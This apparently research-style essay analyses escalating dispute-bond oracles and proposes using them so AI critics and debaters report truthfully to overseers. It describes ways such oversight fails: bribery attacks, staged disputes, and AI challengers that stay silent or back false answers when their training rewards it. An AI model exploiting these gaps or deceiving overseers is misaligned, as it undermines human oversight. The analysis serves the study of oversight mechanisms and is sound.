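# Escalating Dispute Bonds as a Truthful-Reporting Mechanism for AI Oversight

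## The reporting problem and the terms of the game

An escalating dispute bond is a stake that someone posts to challenge a reported fact. Anyone who disagrees can post a larger stake on another answer, usually twice the last one, until nobody objects or the stakes reach a limit. Those who backed the final answer get their stakes back with a profit, which comes from the stakes on the other answers. The scheme was developed on blockchains, where programs called smart contracts hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. *Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2015; version dated February 2018) describes its use on a platform for betting on real events. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (Williams and Peterson, 2019) then proved that, under stated assumptions, players dispute false reports and leave true ones alone. This appeals to anyone who must rely on AI systems because, under those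 assumptions, the game gets true answers from self-interested reporters even when the party that needs the answer cannot observe it.

Smart contracts need such a scheme because they can verify a calculation but can't observe events outside the blockchain. If a contract holds bets on an election, somebody has to report who won, and that person may have bet on the loser. A procedure for supplying such facts is called an oracle. Williams and Peterson require that lying cost an oracle's operators more than everything they could gain by it, including winnings from side bets that the oracle's designers never see.

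A person overseeing an AI system is in much the same position. *LLM Wardens* (2026) notes that people struggle to keep pace with the volume and complexity of what models produce. The problem is worst where the model outperforms the person evaluating it. The model is not a neutral source either, because if training rewards answers that reviewers approve, a convincing wrong answer is rewarded as much as a right one. So both the contract and the overseer must act on an answer they cannot easily check, from a party that may gain by getting it wrong.

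### Paying people to agree

One way to get a fact from strangers is to ask many of them and pay those whose answers agree. Buterin (2014), in *SchellingCoin*, proposed this for prices, temperatures and the results of computations. Each user first submits a scrambled version of an answer, which commits them to it without revealing it, and then reveals the answer in the next block. A contract on the blockchain sorts the answers and pays everyone whose answer falls between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The name comes from the Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to pick it. For example, two separated prisoners who must choose the same number from a list of eight will mostly choose 100000 if it is on the list. The scheme relies on the truth being the strongest Schelling point.

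Sztorc's *Truthcoin* (2015) built a betting system around the same hope, that a group of "self-selected, anonymous, greedy users" would settle bets honestly. It also took money from the minority, and took more when the vote was close. A voter who hears "let's all vote B" then has to wonder whether the speaker plans to vote A and collect from those who believed it. That suspicion deters collusion only while promises are unreliable. An Ethereum Foundation post pointed out in August 2015 that blockchains are very good at making promises reliable, since colluders can lock up money in a contract that pays out only if they voted as agreed.

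A cheaper attack had already appeared by then. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) credits it to Andrew Miller. Suppose each voter who sides with the majority earns P. An attacker who wants the false answer to win credibly promises to pay P plus a small amount, ε (epsilon), to everyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the true answer wins. A single voter's payoffs are as follows.

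| What most others do | Vote true | Vote false, no bribe | Vote false, with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote true | P | 0 | P + ε |
| Vote false | 0 | P | P |

Without the bribe, a voter does best by voting with the majority. With it, voting false pays more whichever answer wins, as the last column shows when compared with the "Vote true" column. If P is 10 and ε is 1, a voter who votes false gets 11 instead of 10 if the true answer wins, and 10 instead of nothing if the false answer wins. When voters reason this way, they vote false, the false answer wins, and the attacker pays nothing because the bribe is due only if the true answer wins. Voters don't need to believe the attack will succeed, because the bribe more than covers what they would lose if it fails.

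If voters in the minority can lose a large deposit, the bribe has to exceed that deposit and not just the reward. The attacker must then show that they have much more money, though a successful attack still costs them nothing. Buterin also considered letting voters in each round decide who deserved payment in the previous round. An attacker can get around that by actually paying to corrupt one future round, because voters in all the earlier rounds will expect it and vote the way the attacker wants.

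Real voters have taken bribes less often than the table predicts. Kleros, a service that draws token holders at random to act as jurors, met the attack in a pilot that was running in 2018, when attackers tried to get pictures of cats accepted as pictures of the "doge" meme dog. According to Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2*, smart contracts guaranteed the bribes. In the last possible round of one case, where jurors knew they could not lose by taking the bribe, they took it with 24 of 122 votes. Across all the guaranteed bribes, they did so with 33 of 163. I would not put much weight on this result, because the jurors came from only 49 addresses, Kleros suspected that they wanted the project to succeed, and several said the bribes were too small. A model trained to maximise its payoff would not refuse a bribe out of goodwill towards the project.

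### From votes to bonds

Williams and Peterson trace the weakness to the payment rule, which rewards agreement with the majority whether or not the majority tells the truth. They also doubt that Schelling points apply, because the idea assumes that people cannot talk beforehand or make binding agreements, and people on an open blockchain can do both. Their remedy is to let someone other than the voters decide which voters told the truth. Whoever pays for the next answer makes that judgment and stops paying fees to tokens used to vote for a false answer. A large coalition can still force through a false answer, but its tokens should then lose value.

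Dispute bonds avoid the delay of asking every token holder about every question. A proposer submits an answer with a stake behind it, and the answer stands unless a challenger posts a dispute bond on a different one. Each further challenge needs a larger bond, and only a dispute that reaches the final level triggers the fork, in which all token holders must commit their tokens to one outcome. The fork is mainly a deterrent. If everyone expects it to favour the truth, then anyone who sees a false answer can profit by disputing it, and a proposer who foresees this has no reason to submit one.

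Proving that expectation takes some game theory. A dominant strategy is one that is best whatever the other players do, such as voting for the false answer under Miller's bribe. Williams and Peterson would have liked a mechanism in which honesty is dominant for everyone, but they settle for something weaker. They leave open whether such a mechanism can exist when the central contract has no access to the true answer.

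The proof for the bond game works by backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move to its first. Suppose two players can cooperate or cheat each other over exactly ten rounds. Nobody can punish cheating after round ten, so both cheat in that round. They then have no future cooperation to protect in round nine, so both cheat there too, and so on back to round one. Buterin called this conclusion absurd in practice, arguing that people cannot follow recursion to arbitrary depth. His objection also has some force against dispute bonds, but less, because ten doublings multiply a stake by about a thousand, which keeps the chain short.

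Backward induction yields a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by deviating at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. This rules out empty threats. If a landlord threatens a lawsuit costing $1,000 over a $10 debt, a tenant who believes the threat will pay, but these strategies are not subgame perfect because the landlord would not sue if the tenant refused. This matters for dispute bonds because the threat of a fork must be believable even though a fork should almost never happen.

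The last term, common knowledge, means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which each student has privately heard that the instructor will be late. They all know it, but each may think the others don't. Once one student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

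### Debaters and critics

In AI oversight, the natural candidates for challenger are models that developers already train to argue or to find fault. A debater defends one answer before a judge while another model defends the opposite one. *The Oversight Game* (2025) traces this idea to a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, in which the debate is supposed to bring out information that the judge could not have reached alone. A critic is trained to find faults in an output. A recent example is the auditor in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which flags answers as wrong. Every flagged answer goes to a judge, as does a random share of the unflagged ones, so an auditor cannot hide errors by never flagging anything.

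In the bond game, a challenger picks a side or stays out, a choice that a debater usually does not make. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, assigns each debater one of two opposing statements for three rounds and forbids it to concede. Since the debater must defend its statement regardless, the fact that it does so reveals nothing about whether the statement is true. The challenger's choice does carry information, because a bad choice can lose it the bond. A critic is closer to a challenger, since it can stay silent. But critics and debaters are learned reporters, meaning that their behaviour comes from training and not from working out the game, so a theorem about players who reason their way to the best move does not automatically cover them.

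No published proposal appears to use escalating dispute bonds to train or oversee AI models, so applying the 2019 game to AI outputs is a new construction with no track record.

The nearest precedent predates the proof. Paul Christiano's *Of arguments and wagers* (2014) imagines Alice and Bob arguing before Judy, who has little time or expertise. They bet on what Judy would conclude if she heard them out. If each will risk two dollars to win one, Judy can take both bets and come out a dollar ahead whoever wins. So the stakes rise until the two sides' odds nearly meet, or until Judy's sure profit is enough to pay for her time. The stakes can also be minutes of Judy's attention instead of money. Christiano was thinking about how to oversee very intelligent machines, but his scheme has no doubling bonds and no fork. When a commenter objected that two experts could cooperate to mislead Judy,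 Christiano replied that the scheme works if one of them argues for the truth, and that in general it relies on some experts wanting to do so.

More recent designs use parts of the mechanism. In *Evidence Markets* (2026), traders can stake capital against a language model's ruling on a piece of evidence, but an auction decides who gets to dispute. GenLayer's *Appeals Process* takes bonds for appeals on a blockchain and doubles the number of validators at each round. In *TAO* (2025), proposers and challengers put down deposits over whether a neural network was run correctly, not whether its answer is true.

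### What counts as true

Williams and Peterson define "true" in an unusual way, and their definition may be the most important line in the paper for AI oversight. Each question comes with a finite list of possible outcomes, which always includes Invalid. An outcome is True only if, at the time of the query, it is common knowledge among everyone who uses the oracle that it happened. They say explicitly that matching reality is not enough. If no outcome meets this standard, the True answer is Invalid. As an informal test, they suggest that any user with web access should be able to verify the answer quickly, and they say their mechanism is meant to decide questions that pass.

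The restriction exists because the contract cannot detect lies. Punishing a lie therefore depends on other people agreeing about what the truth was. A token holder who knows the right answer but doubts that the others know it cannot count on the fork to pay out. A question about an election result easily satisfies the restriction.

Suppose a model has written a program of several thousand lines, and the question is whether the program leaks passwords. It does, and one critic has found the leak by tracing a path through the code that nobody else has looked at. Under the 2019 definition, the True answer is Invalid because the leak is not common knowledge. If the critic stakes a bond on "yes", it has backed a false outcome. In the equilibrium that the theorem describes, somebody takes its money by disputing in favour of Invalid, so the critic is penalised for reporting a real leak.

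Overseers most want help with questions that fail this test. If anyone can look up the answer in a minute, an overseer can too, and has little need for bonds.

Argument may offer a way around this, because it can turn a private finding into a public one. Christiano's arguers disagree about how many trees there are in North America, and they keep splitting the question until they disagree about the trees on one hill, which someone can count. Likewise, the critic could publish an input that makes the program leak, and anyone could then run the program on it. But the finding becomes public only after the query, and the definition fixes the truth at the time of the query. A designer would instead have to fix the truth when the final judge (whatever settles a dispute that has reached the top of the ladder) makes its ruling. The designer would then have to show that challengers can predict that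 ruling well enough to stake on it beforehand. Williams and Peterson did not prove their theorem under that assumption, which is much harder to meet when the finding remains difficult to check even after the critic has explained it.

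## How the doubling-bond game is run

Williams and Peterson describe three oracles, A0, A1 and A2. A0 sends every question to all the token holders. A1 lets a proposer's answer stand unless someone disputes it. A2 adds the doubling bonds, so a dispute has to go through a series of them before it reaches the token holders. A designer would run A2, but it is built from parts of A0 and A1.

### A0: every question goes to a fork

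The designers create a fixed set of tokens, the reporting pool, that have no use outside the oracle. Each question arrives with a fee, which the contract shares among the pool's owners before anyone answers. The contract then calls the fork, in which owners name outcomes and the contract puts each owner's tokens in the pile for the outcome they named. Tokens whose owners do not reply go in a pile marked Abstain. The oracle returns the outcome with the largest pile, ignoring Abstain.

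Whoever asks the next question then pays its fee only to tokens that backed the true outcome. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 tokens, of which 600 report Yes, 300 report No and 100 stay silent. The oracle returns Yes. If Yes was true, the next asker excludes the other 400 tokens, and the 600 share the next fee. If No was true, the oracle's false answer stands, but the next asker pays only the 300 tokens that reported No, and the 600 never earn a fee again.

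The drawback of A0 is that all the owners must answer every question. A new user must also work out the true answer to every past question, because the contract can't determine which tokens belong in the pool.

### A1: one dispute, then a fork

In A1, a proposer submits an answer and stakes d tokens on it. Any token holder then has a fixed period to dispute the answer by staking 2d tokens on a different one. If nobody does, the answer stands and the proposer takes back the d tokens. Otherwise, the contract triggers the fork. In the fork, staked tokens must back the answer they were staked on, so a challenger cannot stake on one answer and then vote for another.

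The winners take the losers' stake. A challenger who stakes 20 against a false answer backed by 10 gets back 30, a profit of 50%. New users have to check only the questions that led to a fork.

However, A1 is easy to sabotage. Someone who wants to disrupt the oracle, such as a competitor, can propose a false answer, which costs them d and makes every token holder vote. A larger d would deter saboteurs, but honest proposers would have to put up the larger sum too. Williams and Peterson consider keeping d small and requiring a bond of 10,000d to dispute. They reject this because a challenger would lock up 10,000d to win d, and few people would bother for a return of 0.01%.

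### A2: the ladder

A2 keeps the cheap first step and makes the fork expensive to reach. It runs as follows:

1. The proposer submits an answer with d tokens on it. This is the first tentative outcome.
2. During the first round, any token holder may replace it by staking 2d on another outcome.
3. If someone does, their outcome becomes the tentative outcome and a new round begins. Replacing it now costs 4d, then 8d, and so on. Each round allows one successful challenge.
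4. If a round passes without a challenge, the tentative outcome becomes final and the contract pays out.
5. If a challenger posts a bond of at least M, a threshold that the designers set in advance, the contract calls the fork.

With d = 10 and M = 80, the bonds are 20, 40 and 80, and the third challenge triggers the fork. One sentence in the paper gives the bond in round n as 2ⁿ⁻¹d, which would require a bond of only d for the first challenge. The pseudocode and the proof both use 2ⁿd, which matches the sequence 2d, 4d, 8d.

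Only a fork removes tokens from the reporting pool. A dispute that ends before the fork moves stake between the people who took part.

### Who gets what

Suppose a proposer puts 10 on a false answer and the two sides then fight over it.

| Step | Bond | Total on True | Total on False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 10 on False | 0 | 10 |
| Round 1 | 20 on True | 20 | 10 |
| Round 2 | 40 on False | 20 | 50 |
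| Round 3 | 80 on True | 100 | 50 |

True then wins because either nobody challenges it again or a fork confirms it. Under A2, the winners earn a 40% return, so the True side receives 140 for the 100 it posted. Whoever posted the 20 gets 28, and whoever posted the 80 gets 112. The False side loses all 50, of which 40 goes to the winners. The contract burns the other 10 by sending it to an address nobody can spend from.

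Less money is left over when the first answer is true. Suppose the bonds are 10 on True, 20 on False and 40 on True. The True side has staked 50 and, at a 40% return, is owed 70. The pot holds exactly 70, so the losing stake covers the return with nothing left to burn. A 45% return would require 72.5, and someone outside the game would have to supply the extra 2.5.

Williams and Peterson say their results hold for any return above 0% and below 50%. That may be right about the incentives, but doubling bonds cannot always fund a return above 40%. Longer fights can fund higher returns. If the same fight continues to bonds of 80 on False and 160 on True, the losing stake of 100 could fund a return of nearly 48% on the winning stake of 210.

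A proposer whose true answer goes undisputed gets the stake back and earns nothing from the bonds. This doesn't matter in the paper, where the proposer is also the party that wants the answer, but a designer who relies on outside proposers has to pay them separately.

### Disputing oneself

The burn is meant to stop people from staging disputes. Suppose M is 80 and one person posts all four bonds in the table, taking both sides. The last bond triggers a fork, and the token holders vote for True. Without a burn, this person collects the whole 150, having forced everyone else to vote and lost only the use of their money for a while. With the burn, they lose 10, or 50 if honest challengers post the True bonds first.

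The protection fails when the ladder is very short. If M is 40, the same person can propose the true answer with 10, stake 20 on False and 40 on True, and recover all 70, because nothing is burned. The paper's definition of burning requires an amount greater than zero, so its formula does not meet that definition here. Lowering the return to 30% would fix this, since the contract would then pay out 65 and burn 5.

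A longer ladder also makes sabotage more expensive. With d = 10 and M = 10,240, someone who proposes the truth and takes both sides for ten rounds must lock up 20,470 tokens and loses 1,360 of them, while the same sabotage costs 10 tokens in A1. The loss is about 13% of the last bond, and it stays close to that percentage on longer ladders.

A liar can also dispute their own answer to reduce their penalty. UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters*, a guide to another blockchain oracle, describes a proposer who submits a false answer, sees that an honest challenger is about to dispute it, and disputes it first. In A2, a proposer who has put 10 on a false answer could put 20 on the true one before the challenger does. They would get back 28 of their 30, losing 2 instead of 10. In UMA's example, both sides post 10,000 USDC (a token pegged to the dollar), the winner receives 15,000,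 and the other 5,000 goes to UMA. A proposer who disputes their own lie therefore loses half the bond, compared with a fifth in A2.

Staged disputes would be a serious problem in AI oversight if the final judge were a person, because a model that could escalate disputes to the judge for free could use up that person's time. Some of the losing stake could pay for the judge's time instead of being burned, as long as none of it goes back to whoever staged the dispute.

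### Augur's bonds

Augur, the betting platform, does not simply double the last bond. In the February 2018 version of its white paper, Peterson and colleagues set the bond at

B = 2A − 3S

where A is the total stake on all outcomes and S is the stake already on the outcome that the challenger wants to support. Adding S to both sides gives B + S = 2(A − S). So once the challenger has paid, the new tentative outcome has exactly twice as much stake behind it as all the others combined. If it wins, the losing stake is always half the winning stake, and the return is 50% however the dispute unfolded.

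If the game starts with 10 on True and 20 on False, the total is 30 and the next bond on True is 2 × 30 − 3 × 10 = 30, where plain doubling would require 40. True then has 40 against 20 on False, which is enough to pay True's backers a 50% return if True wins. If the two answers keep alternating, the bonds are 10, 20, 30, 60 and 120, and they continue to double after that.

Backing a third answer late in a dispute is expensive under this formula. After stakes of 10 on True and 20 on False, a challenger who thinks the question is Invalid must stake 60, because Invalid has no stake yet. Under plain doubling, the next stake would be 40 for either True or Invalid. The difference could matter for AI outputs, where Invalid may often be the correct answer under the 2019 definition of truth.

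The November 2019 version of the white paper, also by Peterson and colleagues, keeps the formula but burns 20% of the losing stake. In the example, the contract burns 4 of the 20 staked on False and pays the other 16 to those who staked 40 on True, a 40% return. Every dispute therefore pays the same return and burns something. Plain doubling guarantees the same return but not the burn, so Augur's formula looks like the better starting point for a new design.

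These were Augur's main settings in the two versions. REP is its token, and there were 11 million of them.

| Setting | February 2018 | November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest first stake | 0.35 REP | 0.35 REP |
| Return on a winning bond | 50% | 40% |
| Length of a round | 7 days | Up to 24 hours for the first, up to 7 days for the rest |
| Bond that triggers a fork | 2.5% of all REP | 2.5% of all REP |
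| Most rounds before a fork | 20 | 20 |
| Time to commit tokens in a fork | Up to 60 days | Up to 60 days |
| Tokens not committed in time | Owners can still move them later | Locked for good |

The limit of 20 rounds comes from the case where bonds grow as slowly as possible because two answers keep replacing each other. *What is a fork?*, a guide for Augur users, shows these bonds starting at 0.7 REP after a first stake of 0.35 and reaching 275,251.2 REP in round 20, just above the 275,000 that triggers a fork. Under the 2018 rules, twenty week-long rounds and a 60-day fork could take about 200 days. A fork also suspends disputes over every other question. Augur intended forks to be rare, though a bet tied to NASA's Artemis II mission caused one in 2026, according to The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus to Solve Prediction Markets' Biggest Unanswered Question*.

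Augur lets users fund a large bond together and returns their money if they don't fill it by the end of the round.

In 2018, the 2.5% threshold was meant to deter people from starting a fork just to collect a reward. Augur planned to give 5% more tokens to everyone who committed theirs during a fork. Peterson and colleagues calculated that starting a fork for this reward would be unprofitable if it meant losing at least 1.22% of all tokens on false answers. A final bond of 2.5% guarantees a loss of at least 1.25%.

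Their calculation leaves out the 50% return, which Augur would pay in a fork by creating new tokens. Someone who staged the whole dispute would have staked twice as much on the true answer as on the false one, so the return would replace everything they lost. The 2019 rules drop the 5% reward and cut the return to 40%. Under those rules, a staged dispute between two answers costs at least a third of one percent of all tokens, or about 36,700 REP.

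### Choosing the settings

**The initial stake**, d, is the amount an honest proposer must lock up and a liar risks losing. It also sets the first challenger's reward, which is 0.8d at a return of 40%. The 2019 paper gives no cost for checking an answer because its players already know the truth, but checking a model's output does cost something. If a check costs 1 and one output in a hundred is false, a lone challenger who checks everything needs d to be at least 125 to break even. Better models require a larger stake because their errors are rarer.

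Augur adjusts its first stake automatically. If 1% of first reports were wrong in the previous week, the stake stays the same. If fewer were wrong, it falls by up to half, but never below 0.35 REP. If more were wrong, it rises to at most double.

**The growth factor** is the ratio of each bond to the previous one. Williams and Peterson allow any factor above 1. With a larger factor, a dispute reaches the final judge in fewer rounds, but there is less losing stake to pay the winners. The table shows the worst case, in which the first answer is true and the dispute ends after two challenges.

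| Growth factor | Highest return the pot can always fund | Challenges needed to reach 1,000 times the first stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 46% | 18 |
| 2 | 40% | 10 |
| 3 | 30% | 7 |
| 4 | 24% | 5 |

Doubling is a reasonable compromise, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If rounds are slow and challengers will accept 30%, tripling saves three rounds.

**The threshold M** determines how often disputes reach the final judge. A high M makes it expensive to force a fork, but it adds rounds and so lengthens the worst-case delay. Honest challengers must also be able to raise a bond of that size. If they run out of money before the bond reaches M, a false answer can win without being reviewed by the judge.

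**The return rate** has to be high enough to attract challengers, but raising it shrinks the burn, which makes staged disputes cheaper. A proposer who disputes their own false answer loses 20% of the first stake when the return is 40%, and 50% when the return is 25%.

**The length of a round** must give challengers time to notice a false answer, check it and find the money. UMA's default is two hours, and UMA advises against anything shorter. It suggests a day or more for cases like insurance claims, where payouts are large and rare and the facts need thought. Under Augur's 2019 rules, the next round starts at once after a bond of less than 0.02% of all REP, but waits for the next weekly window after a larger one. Peterson and colleagues wanted to give honest users time to raise money together, because a false answer could otherwise win before they had raised enough. If bonds grow as slowly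 as possible, the waiting starts after the fourteenth challenge.

Models can check many outputs in minutes, so rounds between them could be much shorter. But a round has to be long enough for the slowest challenger the designer is counting on, which may be a person. Williams and Peterson also assume that nobody can stop a dispute from reaching the contract. Anyone who could block disputes for one round could get a false answer accepted, and a short round is easier to block.

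### Other ways to escalate

Reality.eth, another blockchain oracle, is the closest to A2. According to Reality.eth's *White paper*, each new answer needs at least double the previous bond and restarts the clock. Anyone can pay an arbitrator, whom the asker named in advance, to settle the question any time before the clock runs out, but no threshold triggers a final decision. The *White paper* expects people to pay for arbitration once the bond they could win exceeds the arbitrator's fee.

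Users may also repeat an answer someone else has already given, and the payout rules reward both whoever found the answer and whoever defended it. In the white paper's example, Alice gives the right answer first and stakes 1 and later 4 on it. Charlie then defends it with bonds of 16 and 64. Alice gets back 11 for her 5. Charlie gets back 116 for his 80, plus a reward of 100 from whoever asked the question. Without this rule, the profits from an early discovery could go mostly to whoever had the most money. The same could happen in AI oversight if a small critic found an error and a better-funded model posted the large bonds.

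Reality.eth burns none of the bonds, so a person who posts bonds on both sides can recover all of their money unless they call the arbitrator and have to pay the fee.

UMA allows one proposal and one dispute, as in A1, rather than a ladder, and then puts the question to a vote of people who have staked its token. They vote in secret for 24 hours and reveal their votes over the next 24. An outcome needs 65% of the staked tokens to win, and stakers who chose another outcome or did not vote lose some of their stake to the majority. UMA says that 99.8% of requests never reach a vote. But the vote rewards agreement with the majority, which is the payment rule Williams and Peterson set out to avoid.

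Kleros, a service that pays token holders to act as jurors, has a jury decide the case at every step. Each appeal goes to twice as many jurors as before plus one, so a case that starts with three jurors goes to seven, then 15, then 31 (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021, *Kleros*). Because the jurors are paid each time, the cost of an appeal roughly doubles too. Appeals can also move from a specialist court to a more general one, and the last resort is a fork.

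Kleros described how this worked for a list of tokens. If the next jury costs x, the side that lost the last round must put up 3x and the side that won must put up 2x. The jurors take x, and the backers of the eventual winner share the remaining 4x. Those backers make a 33% profit if their side lost the last round and 100% if it won. If only one side raises its money, it wins without another vote.

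Using a jury at every step, as Kleros does, costs more than A2's bonds alone, but someone deciding whether to post the next bond also knows how the last jury voted. In A2, they know only that others staked money on each answer. A developer could copy Kleros by having a cheap model rule on the early rounds and human reviewers rule on the last one, but challengers might learn to predict the cheap model's rulings instead of the truth.

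## Why disputing a false outcome pays, and when it does not

A challenger who stakes tokens against a false answer loses them if that answer wins anyway, so whether the dispute pays depends on what happens in later rounds and in the fork. In Augur's February 2018 white paper, Peterson and colleagues said only that they believed their rewards would lead people to dispute every false outcome. Williams and Peterson turned that belief into two theorems, one for A1 and one for A2. Both theorems assume that token holders will back the truth in a fork, and that assumption needs a separate argument.

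### One dispute

Theorem 5 covers A1, where a single dispute leads straight to the fork. If everyone expects honest play in the fork, this game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the proposer submits the true outcome and nobody disputes it. In that equilibrium, somebody would dispute a false outcome if the proposer submitted one.

The proof starts from the last move, when token holders decide whether to dispute. If the proposer stakes 10, a token holder loses 20 by disputing a true answer and wins 10 by disputing a false one, so token holders dispute only false answers. The proposer foresees this and tells the truth, since a false answer would cost them 10 and never become final.

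This theorem needs no condition on who has staked what, because only the proposer has a stake when the dispute round opens, and the paper assumes at this point that proposers and token holders are different people. On a longer ladder, a potential challenger may already have money on the false answer.

### Many disputes

Theorem 6 reaches the same conclusion for A2, with its doubling bonds. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the proposer tells the truth, and in any round, players would dispute a false tentative outcome and leave a true one alone. The theorem has three premises:

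- Everyone expects honest play in the fork.
- It is common knowledge among token holders that at least one of them has not disputed in favour of a false outcome.
- The return rate, a, is greater than 0 and less than 1/2.

The paper also assumes that players are risk neutral: they care only about their average profit and will risk any sum if the odds are slightly in their favour. They have no budget limits, so they can always afford the next bond. They can talk to each other at no cost but can't make binding agreements, though the paper analyses collusion separately. Because of how the paper defines truth, every player knows which outcome is true.

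The proof begins in the last round before the fork, where the next bond is B. If the tentative outcome is true, anyone who disputes it triggers a fork, the fork confirms it, and the challenger loses B. Staying out costs nothing, so nobody disputes it.

Suppose the tentative outcome is false. A zero-stake challenger, who has put nothing on the false outcome, gains aB by disputing it. If they don't dispute it, they gain nothing from this round and may lose any tokens they staked earlier on the true outcome. Disputing is therefore better by at least aB, whatever other participants do.

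The other token holders know that such a challenger exists, so they expect a dispute. Someone who has staked on the false outcome therefore expects to lose that stake, but can recover part of it by posting the bond on the true outcome themselves. Everyone, including the person who lied, now wants to be the one who disputes, although the rules allow only one of them to do it.

In the round before that, players know what will happen next. Disputing a false outcome again earns aB, because nobody will overturn the true outcome that replaces it. Disputing a true outcome loses B, but there is now a way to recover some of the loss. After staking B on a false outcome, the same person can dispute it in the next round with a bond of 2B on the true one, which earns 2aB. Their total is

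−B + 2aB

which is negative only if a is below 1/2. This is where the third premise comes from. Repeating the trick at higher bonds doesn't help, since every further bond of X on the false outcome again loses X and recovers at most 2aX. The same reasoning carries back to the first round and then to the proposer, who tells the truth.

With a first stake of 10, a fork at 80 and a return of 40%, the numbers are as follows.

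| Round | Bond | Profit from disputing a false outcome | Best result from disputing a true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (last) | 80 | 32 | −80 |
| 2 | 40 | 16 | −40 + 32 = −8 |
| 1 | 20 | 8 | −20 + 16 = −4 |

Except in the last round, the penalty for disputing a true outcome is only a fifth of the bond. There would be no penalty at a return of 50%, the rate Augur paid in 2018.

Williams and Peterson say their results hold if each bond is k times the last, for any k above 1, but this requires the limit on the rate of return, a, to change with k. A challenger who disputes a true outcome loses their bond of B. They can then stake kB on the true outcome and earn akB, so a must be below 1/k to keep this from being profitable. Suppose a designer makes each bond triple the last and keeps the 40% return. Someone could then stake 10 on a false outcome and 30 on the true one, losing 10 and gaining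 12. The losing stake could not fund that return, so the danger arises when a designer adds outside money to the rewards to attract more challengers.

### Without a zero-stake challenger

The second premise matters because a person with money on the false outcome may prefer to let it stand. Consider the last round again. Someone has F tokens on the false outcome and T on the true one, and believes that another player will dispute with probability q. Their expected payoffs are:

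- If they dispute: aT − F + aB
- If they stay out: q(aT − F) + (1 − q)(aF − T)

The second line has two parts because the false outcome loses if another player disputes it and wins if nobody does. Subtracting one line from the other shows that they should dispute only if

(1 − q)(1 + a)(F − T) < aB

The left side is what they expect to give up by overturning an outcome that might have survived, and the right side is the profit on the new bond.

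Suppose the same person has 40 on the false outcome and nothing on the true one, the next bond is 80, and the return is 40%. If they dispute, they lose 40 and gain 32, a net loss of 8. If they stay out, they lose 40 if somebody else disputes and gain 16 if nobody does. Staying out is better unless they think the chance of somebody else disputing is above about 43%. Someone who has funded every bond on the false side of a long dispute has nearly two thirds of the next bond's value at stake, which raises the threshold to about 57%.

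So if everyone who can pay for the next bond has this much staked on the false outcome, their expectations are self-fulfilling. Each wants to make the dispute if they expect one, but if they expect silence, they all stay silent and the false outcome wins. The zero-stake challenger rules out the silent case because their choice does not depend on q.

However, the premise is stronger than necessary for the proof. At a 40% return, the inequality holds for every value of q if F − T is less than two sevenths (about 29%) of B. On a doubling ladder, whoever posted the standing false answer has put B/2 on it. All the earlier bonds on that answer add up to less than B/6, so anyone else who backed it is below the limit and will dispute it anyway. If we consider only stakes in the dispute, the game therefore needs just one person, other than whoever posted the standing answer, who can afford the bond.

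Outside interests are a bigger problem. The premise counts only tokens that people have staked in the dispute, and the proof leaves side bets out of the challengers' payoffs. If a holder also stands to gain s from the false outcome, the condition becomes

(1 − q)[(1 + a)(F − T) + s] < aB

Someone with no tokens in the dispute meets the premise as written but can still have a reason to stay silent, such as a side bet that pays 100 if the false answer wins. In the first round, the bond is 20 and the profit from disputing is 8, so they will dispute only if they are more than 92% sure that somebody else would do it anyway. By the time the bond is 320, the profit is 128 and they will dispute regardless, but the bond can't get that high unless others dispute first. An AI challenger whose training rewards it when a particular answer is accepted would be in the same position, so a designer has to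 check for outside incentives as well as posted bonds.

### How sure a challenger must be

The players in the theorem know the truth, so the proof never asks how confident a challenger has to be. A critic looking at a model's output usually has some doubt. Let p be the probability that the outcome it backs will win. It gains aB with probability p and loses B otherwise, so a bond is worth posting only if

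p > 1/(1 + a)

At a return of 40%, a challenger expects to profit only if it is more than 71.4% sure of winning. If every critic thinks an output is 70% likely to be wrong, nobody disputes it and it becomes final. On a yes-or-no question, either answer will go undisputed if every critic puts the chance of "yes" between 29% and 71%. An undisputed answer is therefore weaker evidence than the theorem suggests, even when all the critics are honest and careful.

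A designer can lower this confidence threshold by raising the return, but only to a point. If each bond is k times the last and the losing stakes fund the profit, the return cannot exceed 1/k, so the threshold cannot fall below k/(1 + k). That minimum is two thirds when bonds double and three quarters when they triple. Outside money could raise the return above 1/k, but disputing true answers would then become profitable. A smaller growth factor lowers the minimum threshold, to 60% if each bond is one and a half times the last, but requires more rounds.

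The table shows how both kinds of threshold change with the return on a doubling ladder. The last two columns apply to someone who knows the standing answer is false but has tokens on it.

| Return rate | Confidence of winning needed to dispute | Chance of another dispute needed, with B/2 on the false outcome | The same, with nearly 2B/3 on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 71% | 43% | 57% |
| 30% | 77% | 54% | 65% |
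| 20% | 83% | 67% | 75% |
| 10% | 91% | 82% | 86% |

Cutting the return makes staged disputes more expensive, but it also leaves more doubtful answers undisputed. Doubt is normal for AI outputs, so I would keep the return close to 40% and look for other ways to discourage staged disputes.

Disputing pays only if the critic is confident enough that it will win. If the final judge makes mistakes, that confidence is lower than the critic's confidence that it is right. Suppose a critic is 80% sure that a program has a bug, and the judge rules correctly 85% of the time whichever side is right. The critic wins if it is right and the judge agrees (68%), or if it is wrong and the judge errs in its favour (3%). Its total chance of winning is 71%, just short of what it needs for the dispute to pay.

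A risk-averse challenger must be even more confident before disputing. If losing half its money is as bad for a challenger as doubling it is good, it needs to be about 73% sure of winning when the bond is a tenth of its money, and 79% sure when the bond is half. Since bonds double, a cautious challenger with limited funds needs more confidence to keep disputing as the dispute goes on.

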